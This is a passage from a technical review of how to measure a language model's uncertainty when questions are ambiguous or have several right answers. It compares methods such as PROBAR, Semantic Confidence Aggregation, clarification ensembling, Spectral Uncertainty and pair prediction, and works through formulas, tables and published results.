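But this only helps users who accept whichever reading the model picks. *Why Don't You Know?* also includes 539 questions with key details removed so that no reading is more likely than another. AmbigQA's standard would accept a stable answer to one reading, but here a reply is correct only if the model asks for clarification, which the models almost never did. They usually chose a reading and kept to it, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. When the researchers mixed these questions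 with single-answer ones, the score for consistency fell from 0.511 to 0.358.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a weak link between semantic entropy and errors on highly ambiguous questions. This is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' result, because both studies used AmbigQA. They used different models and scores, and Yang and colleagues tested only one model on AmbigQA, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Cole and colleagues had earlier found that sampling-based confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities on ambiguous questions. That is a reason to prefer sampling-based confidence, but ambiguity could still make it less reliable.

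### What each study counts as success

The studies ask their scores to predict different things:

| Study | What the model has to give | What the score has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, token scores | All the answers | Whether each item is right |
| Yang and colleagues, consistency and stated confidence | All the answers | Whether more than half of the list is right |
| Wang and colleagues | One answer | Whether it matches any valid answer |
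| *Why Don't You Know?*, "name one" questions | One answer | Whether it matches any valid answer |
| Tomov and colleagues | One answer | How far the model's probabilities are from frequencies in Wikipedia |

This mostly resolves the apparent conflict between MAQA and MACE. Wang and colleagues found that average consistency fell far below accuracy as the number of right answers grew. Yang and colleagues did not test calibration, and their AUROC for multi-answer questions would have stayed the same if confidence had fallen equally on all of them. The mixed sets offer a fairer comparison. On these, the ranking performance of consistency fell modestly, by 0.019 on average in MAQA and by 0.049 for Llama 3.1 70B in MACE.

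The conflict with Tomov and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the same model can do well by one study's standard and badly by another's. A model might always answer "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle, and list all three components when asked for all of them. It would always be right by Wang and colleagues' standard and do perfectly on MAQA, but it would be far from Tomov and colleagues' target, like the model that always says Elsa.

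The general conclusions that people might draw from each study do conflict. Yang and colleagues write that consistency works "regardless of single- or multi-answers", which is too broad, since the "name one" studies found that it gets worse. But Tomov and colleagues' near-random results don't show that agreement is useless on every question with several answers, because it can still work well when the question asks for all of them.

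### What it costs to ask for everything

A developer could use this result by asking the model for a full list that the user doesn't see, even when the user wants only one answer. But a full list requires more knowledge than a single answer. Suppose a model always includes Germany, Austria and Hungary in its list of countries on the Danube, then adds two different wrong guesses each time. Two such lists share three of the seven countries they name between them, an agreement of 0.43. This low agreement is a good reason to doubt the lists, but the model might have named a correct country every time if asked for only one.

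Testing the method also requires someone to decide whether a list is complete. Wang and colleagues used the wording "Name one" partly to avoid giving partial credit for incomplete lists. They still left out languages spoken in more than six countries, such as English, which is spoken in dozens, because they judged that nobody could reliably check such a list.

Long lists are also hard to compare. Suppose a question has 30 right answers, and a model includes each one independently with a probability of 0.9 and never adds a wrong one. Two runs will both include or both omit a given item with a probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so they will produce the same list with a probability of $0.82^{30}$, or about 0.3%. Almost every list would form its own semantic cluster, and semantic entropy would be close to its maximum even though every item is right. With three right answers, the lists would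 match 55% of the time. Measuring overlap avoids this problem, since two of the long lists would typically share about 82% of their items. But lists that contain a few wrong items could also overlap by 82%, so the figure alone doesn't show whether every item is right.

Some questions have no complete list of correct answers to ask for. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. A developer could ask for ten such animals instead, but two correct lists could have no animal in common.

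## Can confidence be added up over all the valid answers?

Nobody can list every desert animal, but it is usually easy to tell whether a particular animal lives in the desert. A confidence score can therefore check each sampled answer separately instead of comparing the answers with one another. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, proposed a score of this kind called PROBAR, for the probability a model gives to adequate responses. Wang and colleagues proposed Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), which adds up the model's own probabilities without checking the answers.

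### Counting the adequate answers

PROBAR starts with $N$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a question $x$. A judge looks at each answer separately and decides whether it is adequate, which means the same as valid here. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. If $a(x, y)$ is 1 for an adequate answer and 0 for an inadequate one, the score is

$$\text{PROBAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a(x, y_n)$$

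With a perfect judge, this share estimates $v$, the probability of a valid answer, which is 0.9 for both painkiller questions. The estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. At that value of $v$, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.09.

Ilia and Aziz illustrate the idea with several imaginary models that answer "What is a date?", which could mean a fruit, a day on the calendar or a romantic meeting. One model spreads its answers evenly over sensible meanings. Another spreads its answers just as evenly, but some of them are nonsense. The two models have the same semantic entropy, but only the first has a PROBAR of 1. A third model mostly repeats one nonsensical answer, so both its entropy and its PROBAR are low.

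PROBAR scores the question rather than any particular answer. If nine of ten sampled answers are adequate and the user receives the inadequate one, PROBAR is still 0.9.

### The tests on OPT

Ilia and Aziz compared PROBAR with entropy over wordings, semantic entropy and P(Adequate) on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten answers per question to compute the scores. In the two question-answering tests, they also took the model's greedy answer, built from the most likely token at each step, and measured how well each score predicted whether that answer was right. P(Adequate) is a version of P(True) in which the OPT model is given its own ten answers and rates the greedy one as plausible or not.

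Abg-COQA has questions about short passages, some of which are ambiguous. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a large red book and later a green one, so the final question, "What colour was it?", has two right answers. PROBAR had the highest AUROC on 123 ambiguous questions, on 123 clear ones and on the two sets together, except in one case where semantic entropy was about as good. On a further 260 questions, PROBAR was at least as good as the other scores for every model except OPT 13B.

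In the second test, the models had to supply the next word of an unfinished passage, where many words may fit. For each of 100 passages, about 40 people had already suggested a word, and a model's word counted as right if it matched any of theirs. OPT is trained to predict the next word, so it seldom fails at this. To create failures, the researchers gave the model an unrelated passage of the same length. PROBAR had the highest AUROC for all four models.

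The third test used 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which the models answered from memory. PROBAR did best for three of the models but not for OPT 13B. OPT's answers varied mainly in wording, so PROBAR had little harmless variety in meaning to correct for.

These comparisons used an adjusted form of semantic entropy, $1 - H/\ln J$, where $J$ is the number of clusters found. Ilia and Aziz made the adjustment because they thought the raw values were misleading when the number of clusters differs between questions. With it, a model that splits its answers evenly between two cities has a confidence of 0, and so does a model that names ten different cities. Kuhn and colleagues had found that counting clusters captures most of the signal on trivia, so the adjustment probably weakened semantic entropy, PROBAR's main competitor.

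To test PROBAR with a judge that made no mistakes, the researchers labelled the answers to 50 ambiguous Abg-COQA questions by hand. With these labels, PROBAR beat semantic entropy by a wide margin for all four models, even though people had also grouped the answers for semantic entropy. PROBAR with an automatic judge also beat this hand-grouped version, so better clustering would not have closed the gap. The automatic judge had an advantage, though, because the researchers had used the same 50 questions to choose its model and prompt.

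### What the judge has to know

The judge must identify which answers are valid, and in these tests it was a stronger model than the one it judged. Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) judged the answers on Abg-COQA and the next-word task, and Mistral-Small (22 billion) judged those on AmbigQA. Both are instruction-tuned models from 2024, two years newer than OPT.

The judge was given the passage on Abg-COQA and mostly needed to read it correctly, but on AmbigQA it was given only the question and the answer and had to rely on its training. Suppose OPT answers a question about the Danube with Germany, Austria, Hungary and France equally often. If the judge, Mistral, rejects France, PROBAR is 0.75, which is the correct value of $v$. But the information that France is wrong came from Mistral, and OPT may have been guessing.

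This makes the comparison with semantic entropy unequal, because semantic entropy has no outside source of facts, but the score isn't wrong for that reason, since nobody can calculate $v$ without knowing which answers are valid. PROBAR's advantage on questions with little harmless variety also suggests the judge's knowledge mattered. On the clear Abg-COQA questions, Ilia and Aziz attribute the advantage to confident mistakes by OPT that the judge recognised.

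P(Adequate) did worse than PROBAR, which could be because it uses OPT instead of Mistral as the judge, or because it rates only the greedy answer instead of adding up verdicts on ten answers. Letting OPT judge all ten answers, or letting Mistral judge only the greedy one, would show which difference mattered, but the study reports neither test.

A strong judge could also be used to check an answer before showing it to the user. Ilia and Aziz tried something similar on the 50 hand-labelled questions. They picked at random from the answers the judge accepted, and gave no answer when it accepted none. The share of right answers rose from 60% to 63% for OPT 2.7B and from 68% to 74% for OPT 30B, stayed at 72% for OPT 6.7B, and fell from 74% to 67% for OPT 13B. With so few questions, these changes could easily be due to chance.

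The judge itself was right about 76% of the time on the hand-labelled Abg-COQA answers. For OPT 30B, the published figures imply that it accepted about 80% of the adequate answers and 28% of the inadequate ones, so on average

$$\text{PROBAR} \approx 0.80\,v + 0.28\,(1 - v)$$

A question with $v = 0.9$ would score about 0.75, and one with $v = 0.1$ about 0.33. The score still ranks questions correctly if these error rates are the same for every question, but it is no longer calibrated. Errors that depend on the question are worse. A judge that lacks the fact that the Danube touches Moldova will reject Moldova as an answer, however many samples it evaluates.

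A small manual check of the next-word task included five cases where OPT had received the wrong passage. In those cases, the judge accepted 20 of the 25 words that didn't fit the original passage. This is hard to reconcile with PROBAR's high AUROC on the task, although five passages is a small sample.

Nobody checked the AmbigQA judge by hand. Ilia and Aziz treat PROBAR's good results there as indirect evidence that the judge worked. But another language model, GPT-3.5, marked the greedy answers, and its instructions let it accept answers that were not on the reference list if its training data supported them. If GPT-3.5 and Mistral shared a misconception, PROBAR would get credit for predicting a wrong mark. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that changing the prompt can also change a judge model's verdicts.

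### Newer models as their own judges

A model adds no outside knowledge when it judges its own answers, and newer models seem to judge theirs better than OPT does. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested seven scores on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They left out PROBAR but included P(True), which also relies on a model's verdict on an answer. People marked the answers to 100 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. P(True) ranked first for Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy. It also ranked first for Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.68, but not for the two smaller models.

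These results make a self-judged PROBAR worth testing, but they don't show that it would work. P(True) rates the answer shown to the user, while PROBAR averages verdicts over sampled answers, most of which the user won't see. A model that consistently gives a misconception as its answer may also judge it correct in every sample, which would give a PROBAR of 1 to an answer that is always wrong.

The results of the 2026 study also depended heavily on who marked the answers. When the least accurate automatic judges replaced people, the AUROC of P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.37 on average, to about 0.42. P(True) had been the best of the seven scores. Entropy over wordings, which had been the worst, rose by 0.10 to about 0.62 and overtook it. With more accurate judges, P(True) fell by only 0.06. Marking errors therefore tend to hide the advantage of a good score. PROBAR's advantage over semantic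 entropy on the automatically marked questions may be larger than measured, unless the two judges made the same mistakes.

### Adding up the model's own probabilities

SCA doesn't need a judge. The software draws 20 answers at temperature 1, groups them by meaning, and gives each cluster $C_m$ the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

$$P(C_m) = \sum_{s \in C_m} p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The confidence for the question is the total over all clusters above a threshold $\tau$:

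$$\text{Confidence} = \sum_{m:\,P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

The threshold is meant to remove rare answers that came up by accident, but it made little difference. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the MACE questions to find the best value, which was 0.05. On the remaining questions, the AUROC for the full mixture was 0.767 both with that threshold and with none. Without a threshold, grouping the answers doesn't change the total, so SCA can add up the 20 numbers without comparing meanings.

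The sum can help because wrong guesses tend to be spread over many answers. Suppose one model, asked who held some office, is equally likely to give any of 100 names. Twenty runs will produce about 18 different names, which together cover only 18% of the probability. If a second model gives each of three valid names 30% of the time, twenty runs will almost certainly produce all three, which cover 90%. Response consistency is low for both models, but the sum is high only for the second.

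Two variants show why SCA uses the probabilities as they are. The normalised variant, SNCA, rescales the cluster totals to sum to 1. The frequency variant, SFCA, uses each cluster's share of the 20 answers instead of probabilities. Without a threshold, both variants give every question a confidence of 1, so their AUROC is 0.5. The best thresholds, 0.5 for SNCA and 0.25 for SFCA, raise it to 0.705 and 0.730. But a threshold on shares again penalises questions with many right answers. If six right answers are equally common, each has a share of at most 0.17, so a threshold of 0.25 would discard them all.

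### How SCA counts repeated answers

The explanation above counts each name once, but Wang and colleagues apparently add an answer's probability every time it appears. They note that a cluster's total can exceed 1, and about 10% of LLaMA-3.1-70B's clusters had totals of at least 1. The probabilities of different texts sum to at most 1, so a total can exceed 1 only if repeated answers are counted more than once.

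Counting repeats changes what the sum measures. An answer $s$ turns up in a given run with probability $p(s)$ and then contributes $p(s)$, so the average total over $N$ runs, without a threshold, is

$$N \sum_s p(s)^2$$

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two runs produce exactly the same text. SCA without a threshold therefore measures agreement between runs, which falls when a model divides its probability among several right answers.

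The table compares the two ways of counting for five hypothetical models. It assumes 20 runs and a fixed wording for each answer. Except in the last row, the remaining probability is spread over answers too rare to matter.

| The model's main answers | Consistency | Sum, each text once | Sum, repeats counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16.2 |
| Three right answers at 0.3 each | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
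| Three wrong answers at 0.3 each | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| One wrong answer at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| A hundred guesses at 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

When each distinct text counts once, the model with three right answers scores as well as the model with one. When repeats count, the model with three right answers scores a third as much and ranks below a model that usually gives the same wrong answer, as it does under consistency. Wang and colleagues say that confidence should reflect all the valid answers together, but only counting each text once does this. They don't report results for that method, although it would use the same samples.

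Neither way of counting can distinguish three right answers from three wrong ones, because the two answer distributions are identical. This could easily happen in MACE. For example, a model that has the wrong dates for Pritzker Prize winners might divide its answers among three architects who won in other years. SCA works to the extent that mistakes concentrated on a few answers are rarer than scattered guesses.

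### How much the ranking improves

Wang and colleagues tested SCA on six open models. The AUROCs on the full mixture of questions with one, two, four and six right answers were:

| Model | SCA | Response consistency | Semantic entropy | Average token probability | P(True), from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.685 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.667 |
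| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.754 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.695 | 0.731 | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.763 |

SCA beats consistency for every model, but only by 0.008 to 0.026. Average token probability needs only one answer and is within about 0.01 of SCA for the three largest Qwen models. For many uses, SCA's small gain wouldn't justify its 20 runs. SCA leads for every model except Qwen2.5-32B, where P(True) beats it by 0.032.

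SCA also does worse when the questions are mixed. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, its AUROC is 0.805 on questions with one right answer and 0.767 on the full mixture. It loses about an eighth of its advantage over guessing, while consistency loses about a sixth. We would expect this if SCA is mostly a more precise measure of agreement, because it uses the model's exact probabilities rather than a noisy estimate from the share of 20 runs that give an answer.

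On 500 questions from Natural Questions, consistency had a higher AUROC (0.780) than SCA without a threshold (0.756). A threshold of 0.9 raised SCA's AUROC only to 0.762.

Wang and colleagues present SCA as a calibration method but report only its AUROC, which measures ranking. SCA's totals can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities. Counting each text once would keep the total at or below 1, but three wrong answers would still get 0.9. As with semantic entropy, converting the total to a probability would require a fitted function, which would need to be rechecked when the mix of questions changes.

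### Cost, access and longer answers

Without a threshold, SCA needs only 20 runs. Semantic entropy on the same 20 answers may need up to 190 pairwise comparisons. PROBAR needs one verdict per answer, or fewer if identical answers share a verdict. In Ilia and Aziz's tests on the 50 hand-labelled questions, five samples worked nearly as well as ten, so PROBAR might need five runs and five short judgements. The compute required then depends mostly on the judge's size.

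SCA needs the probability of every token, which many companies don't provide. Wang and colleagues tested it on open models but not on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3, which they used through the providers' interfaces. PROBAR needs only text, so it works with closed models, though users may not be able to control the sampling. For example, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) collected repeated answers and self-judgements from Claude Sonnet 5, whose interface didn't let the researchers set the temperature. PROBAR would then estimate how often answers are valid at the provider's setting, which is probably what matters to someone who uses the model at that setting.

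Long answers are a serious problem for SCA because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token name has a probability of 0.73, while a fifty-token explanation has about 0.005. The probabilities of twenty different correct explanations of that length would add up to only 0.10. Different wordings cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because the model divides its probability among the ways it phrases a single fact. Averaging over tokens would remove the effect of length, but the total would no longer measure how much of the model's probability the samples cover. MACE mostly avoids these problems because its answers are names and numbers, and Wang and colleagues leave longer answers to future work.

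PROBAR is better suited to long answers in principle, because the judge can accept many different explanations or poems. But Ilia and Aziz tested it only on short answers, and they warn that the judge would need checking again for longer ones. A single verdict is also crude for a long reply. When they labelled answers by hand, they counted an answer as adequate if it partly matched a correct one. That may be reasonable for a short answer about a book's colour, but a page of good advice on pain relief shouldn't pass if it includes one dangerous dose. Someone using PROBAR for medical advice would have to define adequacy more strictly and use a judge that can identify dangerous doses.

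## What extra information separates valid variety from ignorance?

Without a judge like PROBAR's, the information missing from the answer distribution must come from another source. Researchers have tried the possible readings of the question, the model's internal activity, and training data with more than one answer per question.

### Splitting the variation by reading

The question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", an example from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, could be about a team or a player. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to measure how much of the variation comes from such ambiguity. One language model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the model under test answers each version several times. If $p_c$ is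 the answer distribution for clarification $c$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, the total entropy splits exactly:

$$H(\bar p) = I(\text{answer};\text{clarification}) + \text{average of } H(p_c)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures variation between readings and is 0 if every reading leads to the same answers. The average entropy measures variation within readings. Hou and colleagues call the variation between readings aleatoric and the variation within them epistemic, assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble of models, the arithmetic is the same but the labels are swapped, because disagreement between models suggests that they lack knowledge rather than that the question is unclear.

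The table applies the formula to four imaginary models, with both World Series readings equally likely:

| Question | The model's answers | Total | Between readings | Within readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series | Yankees for teams, Yogi Berra for players | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| World Series | Yankees or Cardinals for teams, Berra or DiMaggio for players | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Name one renewable energy source" | Solar, wind or hydropower | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
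| "Name one renewable energy source" | Coal, oil or gas | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The split works for the World Series question, where only the guessing model's answers vary within a reading. It fails for the renewable energy and Danube requests because there is nothing to clarify. A clarifying model could force a split by adding details such as "one that uses sunlight", but that would give away an answer, and the result wouldn't show whether the model under test could have found one by itself.

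Some questions are ambiguous and also have several right answers under one of their readings. Suppose a user asks for a headache drug without saying whether they take blood thinners. A well-informed model always suggests acetaminophen to people who take them. To everyone else, it suggests acetaminophen a third of the time and ibuprofen the rest. If both kinds of user are equally likely, the total entropy is 0.64, half of it between readings and half within. The method would label the half within readings, 0.32, as ignorance, although every answer is valid.

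### How well clarification detects ambiguity

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, using the variation between readings to predict which questions people had labelled ambiguous. With GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking GPT-3.5 directly. A small Llama 3 model fine-tuned to write clarifications reached 0.671. Clarifications written by people raised the AUROC to 0.898, so finding the right readings seems to be much of the difficulty. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions written by ChatGPT with more obvious ambiguities, the method reached 0.813 and semantic entropy 0.660.

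Software could also show users the clarified versions of their question and ask which one they meant. In the same study, answering several clarified versions recovered more of the accepted answers than answering the original question.

Spectral Uncertainty, the method in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, splits the variation the same way but uses pairwise similarities instead of clusters. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes a similarity $k$ between every pair of answers, where 1 means identical. The similarities among $n$ answers form a matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, like probabilities, and their entropy, $-\sum \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$, is the von Neumann entropy.

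For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0 for identical answers, 0.33 at a similarity of 0.8, and 0.69 for completely unrelated answers. Semantic entropy would be either 0 or 0.69, depending on whether the two answers fell into the same cluster. The gradual scale suits answers that differ only in detail, such as a year and a full date, but it could understate a serious disagreement if two answers are worded alike and one of them is wrong.

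The researchers had GPT-4o write up to ten clarifications per question and drew ten answers to each. They used the variation between readings to detect ambiguity and the total variation to detect wrong answers. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Model | Semantic entropy | Hou and colleagues' method | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
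| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.762 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

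Spectral Uncertainty clearly outperforms the earlier clarification method on AmbigInst, but the difference for Llama 4 on AmbigQA could easily be chance, since the test had only 200 questions. The comparison with semantic entropy is also uneven, because semantic entropy used ten answers per question, while the clarification methods could use up to a hundred.

Neither study tests whether the variation within readings predicts wrong answers, though both call this part epistemic and a user would need it to decide whether to trust a reply. The total may predict wrong answers well on Natural Questions partly because ambiguity itself causes apparent mistakes, when the model answers one reading and the answer key follows another.

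### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal a lack of knowledge without any comparison of answers. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, try this for questions about a supplied text. They define epistemic uncertainty by the same kind of divergence as Tomov and colleagues, but apply it to each token. Since the true distribution is unknown, they replace it with the same model given the best possible prompt. They prove that the divergence is then at most

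$$2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert$$

where $h$ is the activity in the model's last layer, $h^*$ is what it would be with the ideal prompt, and $W$ is the matrix that converts this activity into token scores.

Nobody can find the ideal prompt, so the researchers estimate the gap from whether the model relies on the supplied text, whether it understands the text, and whether it is honest. They use a small set of labelled examples to find a direction in the model's activity for each of these three features. Scoring an answer then takes three vector multiplications and no extra runs of the model. The method beat other trained detectors by up to 13 points on a 100-point scale that measures how well a score helps to discard wrong answers first.

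This score doesn't fall just because another run might give a different answer, so it could suit a passage that supports several answers, like the one about the red and green books. It is less suited to questions that a model answers from memory, because the ideal model has the same weights as the real one and a single prompt can't supply every fact that training left out. If both models lack a fact, their answers may be identical, and the gap would then be 0 even though neither knows the answer.

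### Predicting two answers at once

Suppose a model gives X and Y a probability of 0.5 each on two different questions. The first question has a single right answer, and the model can't determine whether it is X or Y. On the second, the model has learned that both are right and that people give them equally often. If two experts answer each question independently, the model should predict that they will agree on the first, because only one answer is right, and that they will disagree half the time on the second.

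| | Unsure which answer is right | Knows both are right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of one answer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Probability of X twice | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of Y twice | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of one X and one Y | 0 | 0.5 |
| $p(X,X) - p(X)^2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) measures epistemic uncertainty with the quantity in the last row, which is the probability of seeing X twice minus the probability of seeing it twice in two unrelated draws. If the model is calibrated on pairs, this quantity equals the average squared gap between the model's probability for X and the share of experts who give X. For the unsure model, the true share is either 0 or 1, so the gap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25.

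Sampling an ordinary model twice doesn't provide this information. Separate runs are independent draws from the same distribution, so both models would produce X twice in a quarter of the pairs. The model has to be trained on pairs of real answers to learn how the first should change its prediction of the second. Iterative prompting also shows the model an earlier answer, but without this training the model may not treat it as an expert's reply.

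To train such a model, a developer puts two independent answers after each question. The model learns to predict the first from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. When the model is in use, the software scores a proposed answer $y$ twice, once on its own and once as though an expert had just given the same answer. The confidence is the ratio

$$C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid y)}$$

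This ratio is $0.5/1 = 0.5$ for the unsure model and $0.5/0.5 = 1$ for the one that has learned both answers. A model that has learned four equally common answers also scores $0.25/0.25 = 1$ on each, so the $1/m$ limit no longer applies. Differences in wording can cancel in the same way, because an unusual phrasing lowers both probabilities. The method needs only one sampled answer and no semantic clusters.

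### What the guarantee requires

Johnson and colleagues prove that the share of answers no expert would ever give is at most one minus the average of $C(y)$. For the unsure model, this limit is 0.5, which is exactly its error rate. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The two training answers must be independent draws from the true distribution for the same question.
- The model must be calibrated on pairs. Among all questions for which it makes the same prediction, each pair of answers must occur as often as predicted.
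- The questions must come from the same source as those on which this calibration holds.
- The procedure that selects an answer may use the question only through the model's predictions.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. A particular answer with a confidence of 1 can still be wrong if the model isn't perfectly calibrated, and a widespread misconception would be especially hard to catch if the experts shared it.

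Uncertainty about proportions lowers the confidence too. Suppose a model has learned that Elsa and Anna are both princesses in *Frozen*, but not whether people name Elsa 90% of the time or only 10%. If it gives the two cases equal probability, its probability for Elsa is 0.5. Its probability for Elsa twice is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41, so its probability for a second Elsa after a first is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. Its confidence in Elsa is therefore $0.5/0.82 = 0.61$, and the guarantee allows up to 39% wrong answers, though the model will never give one. Pair prediction avoids lowering confidence for valid variety only when the model has also learned how common each answer is. Tomov and colleagues' divergence has the same problem, though here the result is a cautious limit on errors.

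### Tests on images, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images, each labelled by at least 50 people. They compared each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error. The best pair model's predictions were off by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks, the best of the other methods. When the researchers added more classes and scrambled part of each image, the ensemble's actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its predicted error stayed at 0.014. The pair model predicted an error of 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

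In the second test, which is closer to a chatbot, the researchers trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each request has many true replies, because a reply can name the digit, spell it or say whether it is even. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned them better. The share of false statements was usually no higher than the limit set by the confidence scores. Filtering by these scores left no more false statements than filtering by answer probability or semantic cluster size.

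The scores were not fully reliable, though. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave "Sure, that's six" a confidence of 0.25 and "That's an even number" 0.53. With no knowledge of the digit, calibrated scores would be about 0.1 and 0.5, so the score for "six" was probably too high, unless the model had partial knowledge of it. Some scores exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed replies scored around 10,000. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions about pairs of whole texts. Such predictions would probably be even harder for long replies.

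In a third test, a model with 85 million parameters learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model saw it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the confidence scores led the software to reject every route across the ice and go around the lake instead.

Johnson and colleagues left it to future work to train large language models on paired answers. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a model, so the method's value for ordinary chatbot questions is still unknown.

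### More than two answers

Two answers per question show how much the true probabilities vary, but many different patterns of variation can have the same average and variance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to $k$ independent answers per question, called a $k$-snapshot. The model predicts a mixture of answer distributions instead of a single one. It is higher-order calibrated if, among questions that receive the same prediction, the true answer distributions occur in the predicted proportions.

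Suppose a model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scan may be so ambiguous that doctors would split evenly, or it may be clear to doctors but not to the model. Across a large group of such scans, one doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases, but two opinions per scan can, because doctors will often disagree about the ambiguous scans and never about the clear ones.

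Under higher-order calibration, the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average for the group, but it can still be wrong for every member. If half the scans in a group are evenly ambiguous and half are clear, the average entropy is 0.35, but each scan's true entropy is either 0.69 or 0. The model can't give a more accurate estimate for each scan unless it learns to distinguish the two kinds.

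For yes-or-no questions, pairs of answers are enough to estimate the average Brier entropy, $4p(1-p)$, a measure of spread. This average depends only on the averages of $p$ and $p^2$, and the average of $p^2$ is the probability of seeing "yes" twice. In the X and Y example, the average Brier entropy is $4(0.5-0.5)=0$ for the single-answer question and $4(0.5-0.25)=1$ for the question with two right answers. Estimating the usual logarithmic entropy requires larger snapshots. In tests on CIFAR-10H, the estimates kept improving beyond two labels per image. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles but that people could still identify. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or otherwise unclear.

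Dai and colleagues tested this approach on simulated yes-or-no cases with known probabilities. When each case's snapshot held only a few answers, the predictions matched the snapshots well but were still far from the true mixture of probabilities. The gap narrowed as the snapshots included more answers.

A developer can apply the method to an existing model by grouping the questions that receive similar predictions and recording the snapshots in each group. But the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of possible answers. By the formula that Ahdritz and colleagues prove, about 8,200 pairs per group are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability when there are ten possible answers, and about 69 million are enough when there are 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and real data might need far fewer pairs, but a question such as "Name one person who held this office"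 can easily have more than 1,000 candidate answers.

### Where would the answers come from?

Most training data contain only one answer to each question. Dai and colleagues name two exceptions, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. In ChaosNLI, many people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers can collect more answers to a quiz question but not to a question about a patient's medical outcome, which happens only once, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out.

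The extra information could come from asking several experts, or from asking a large model many times and training a smaller one on its answers. Using the large model costs less, but the smaller one would learn to predict the large model's answers rather than the right ones. If the large model names France and Spain equally often as countries on the Danube, a smaller model that learns this perfectly will have a confidence of 1 in both, even though the river flows through neither.

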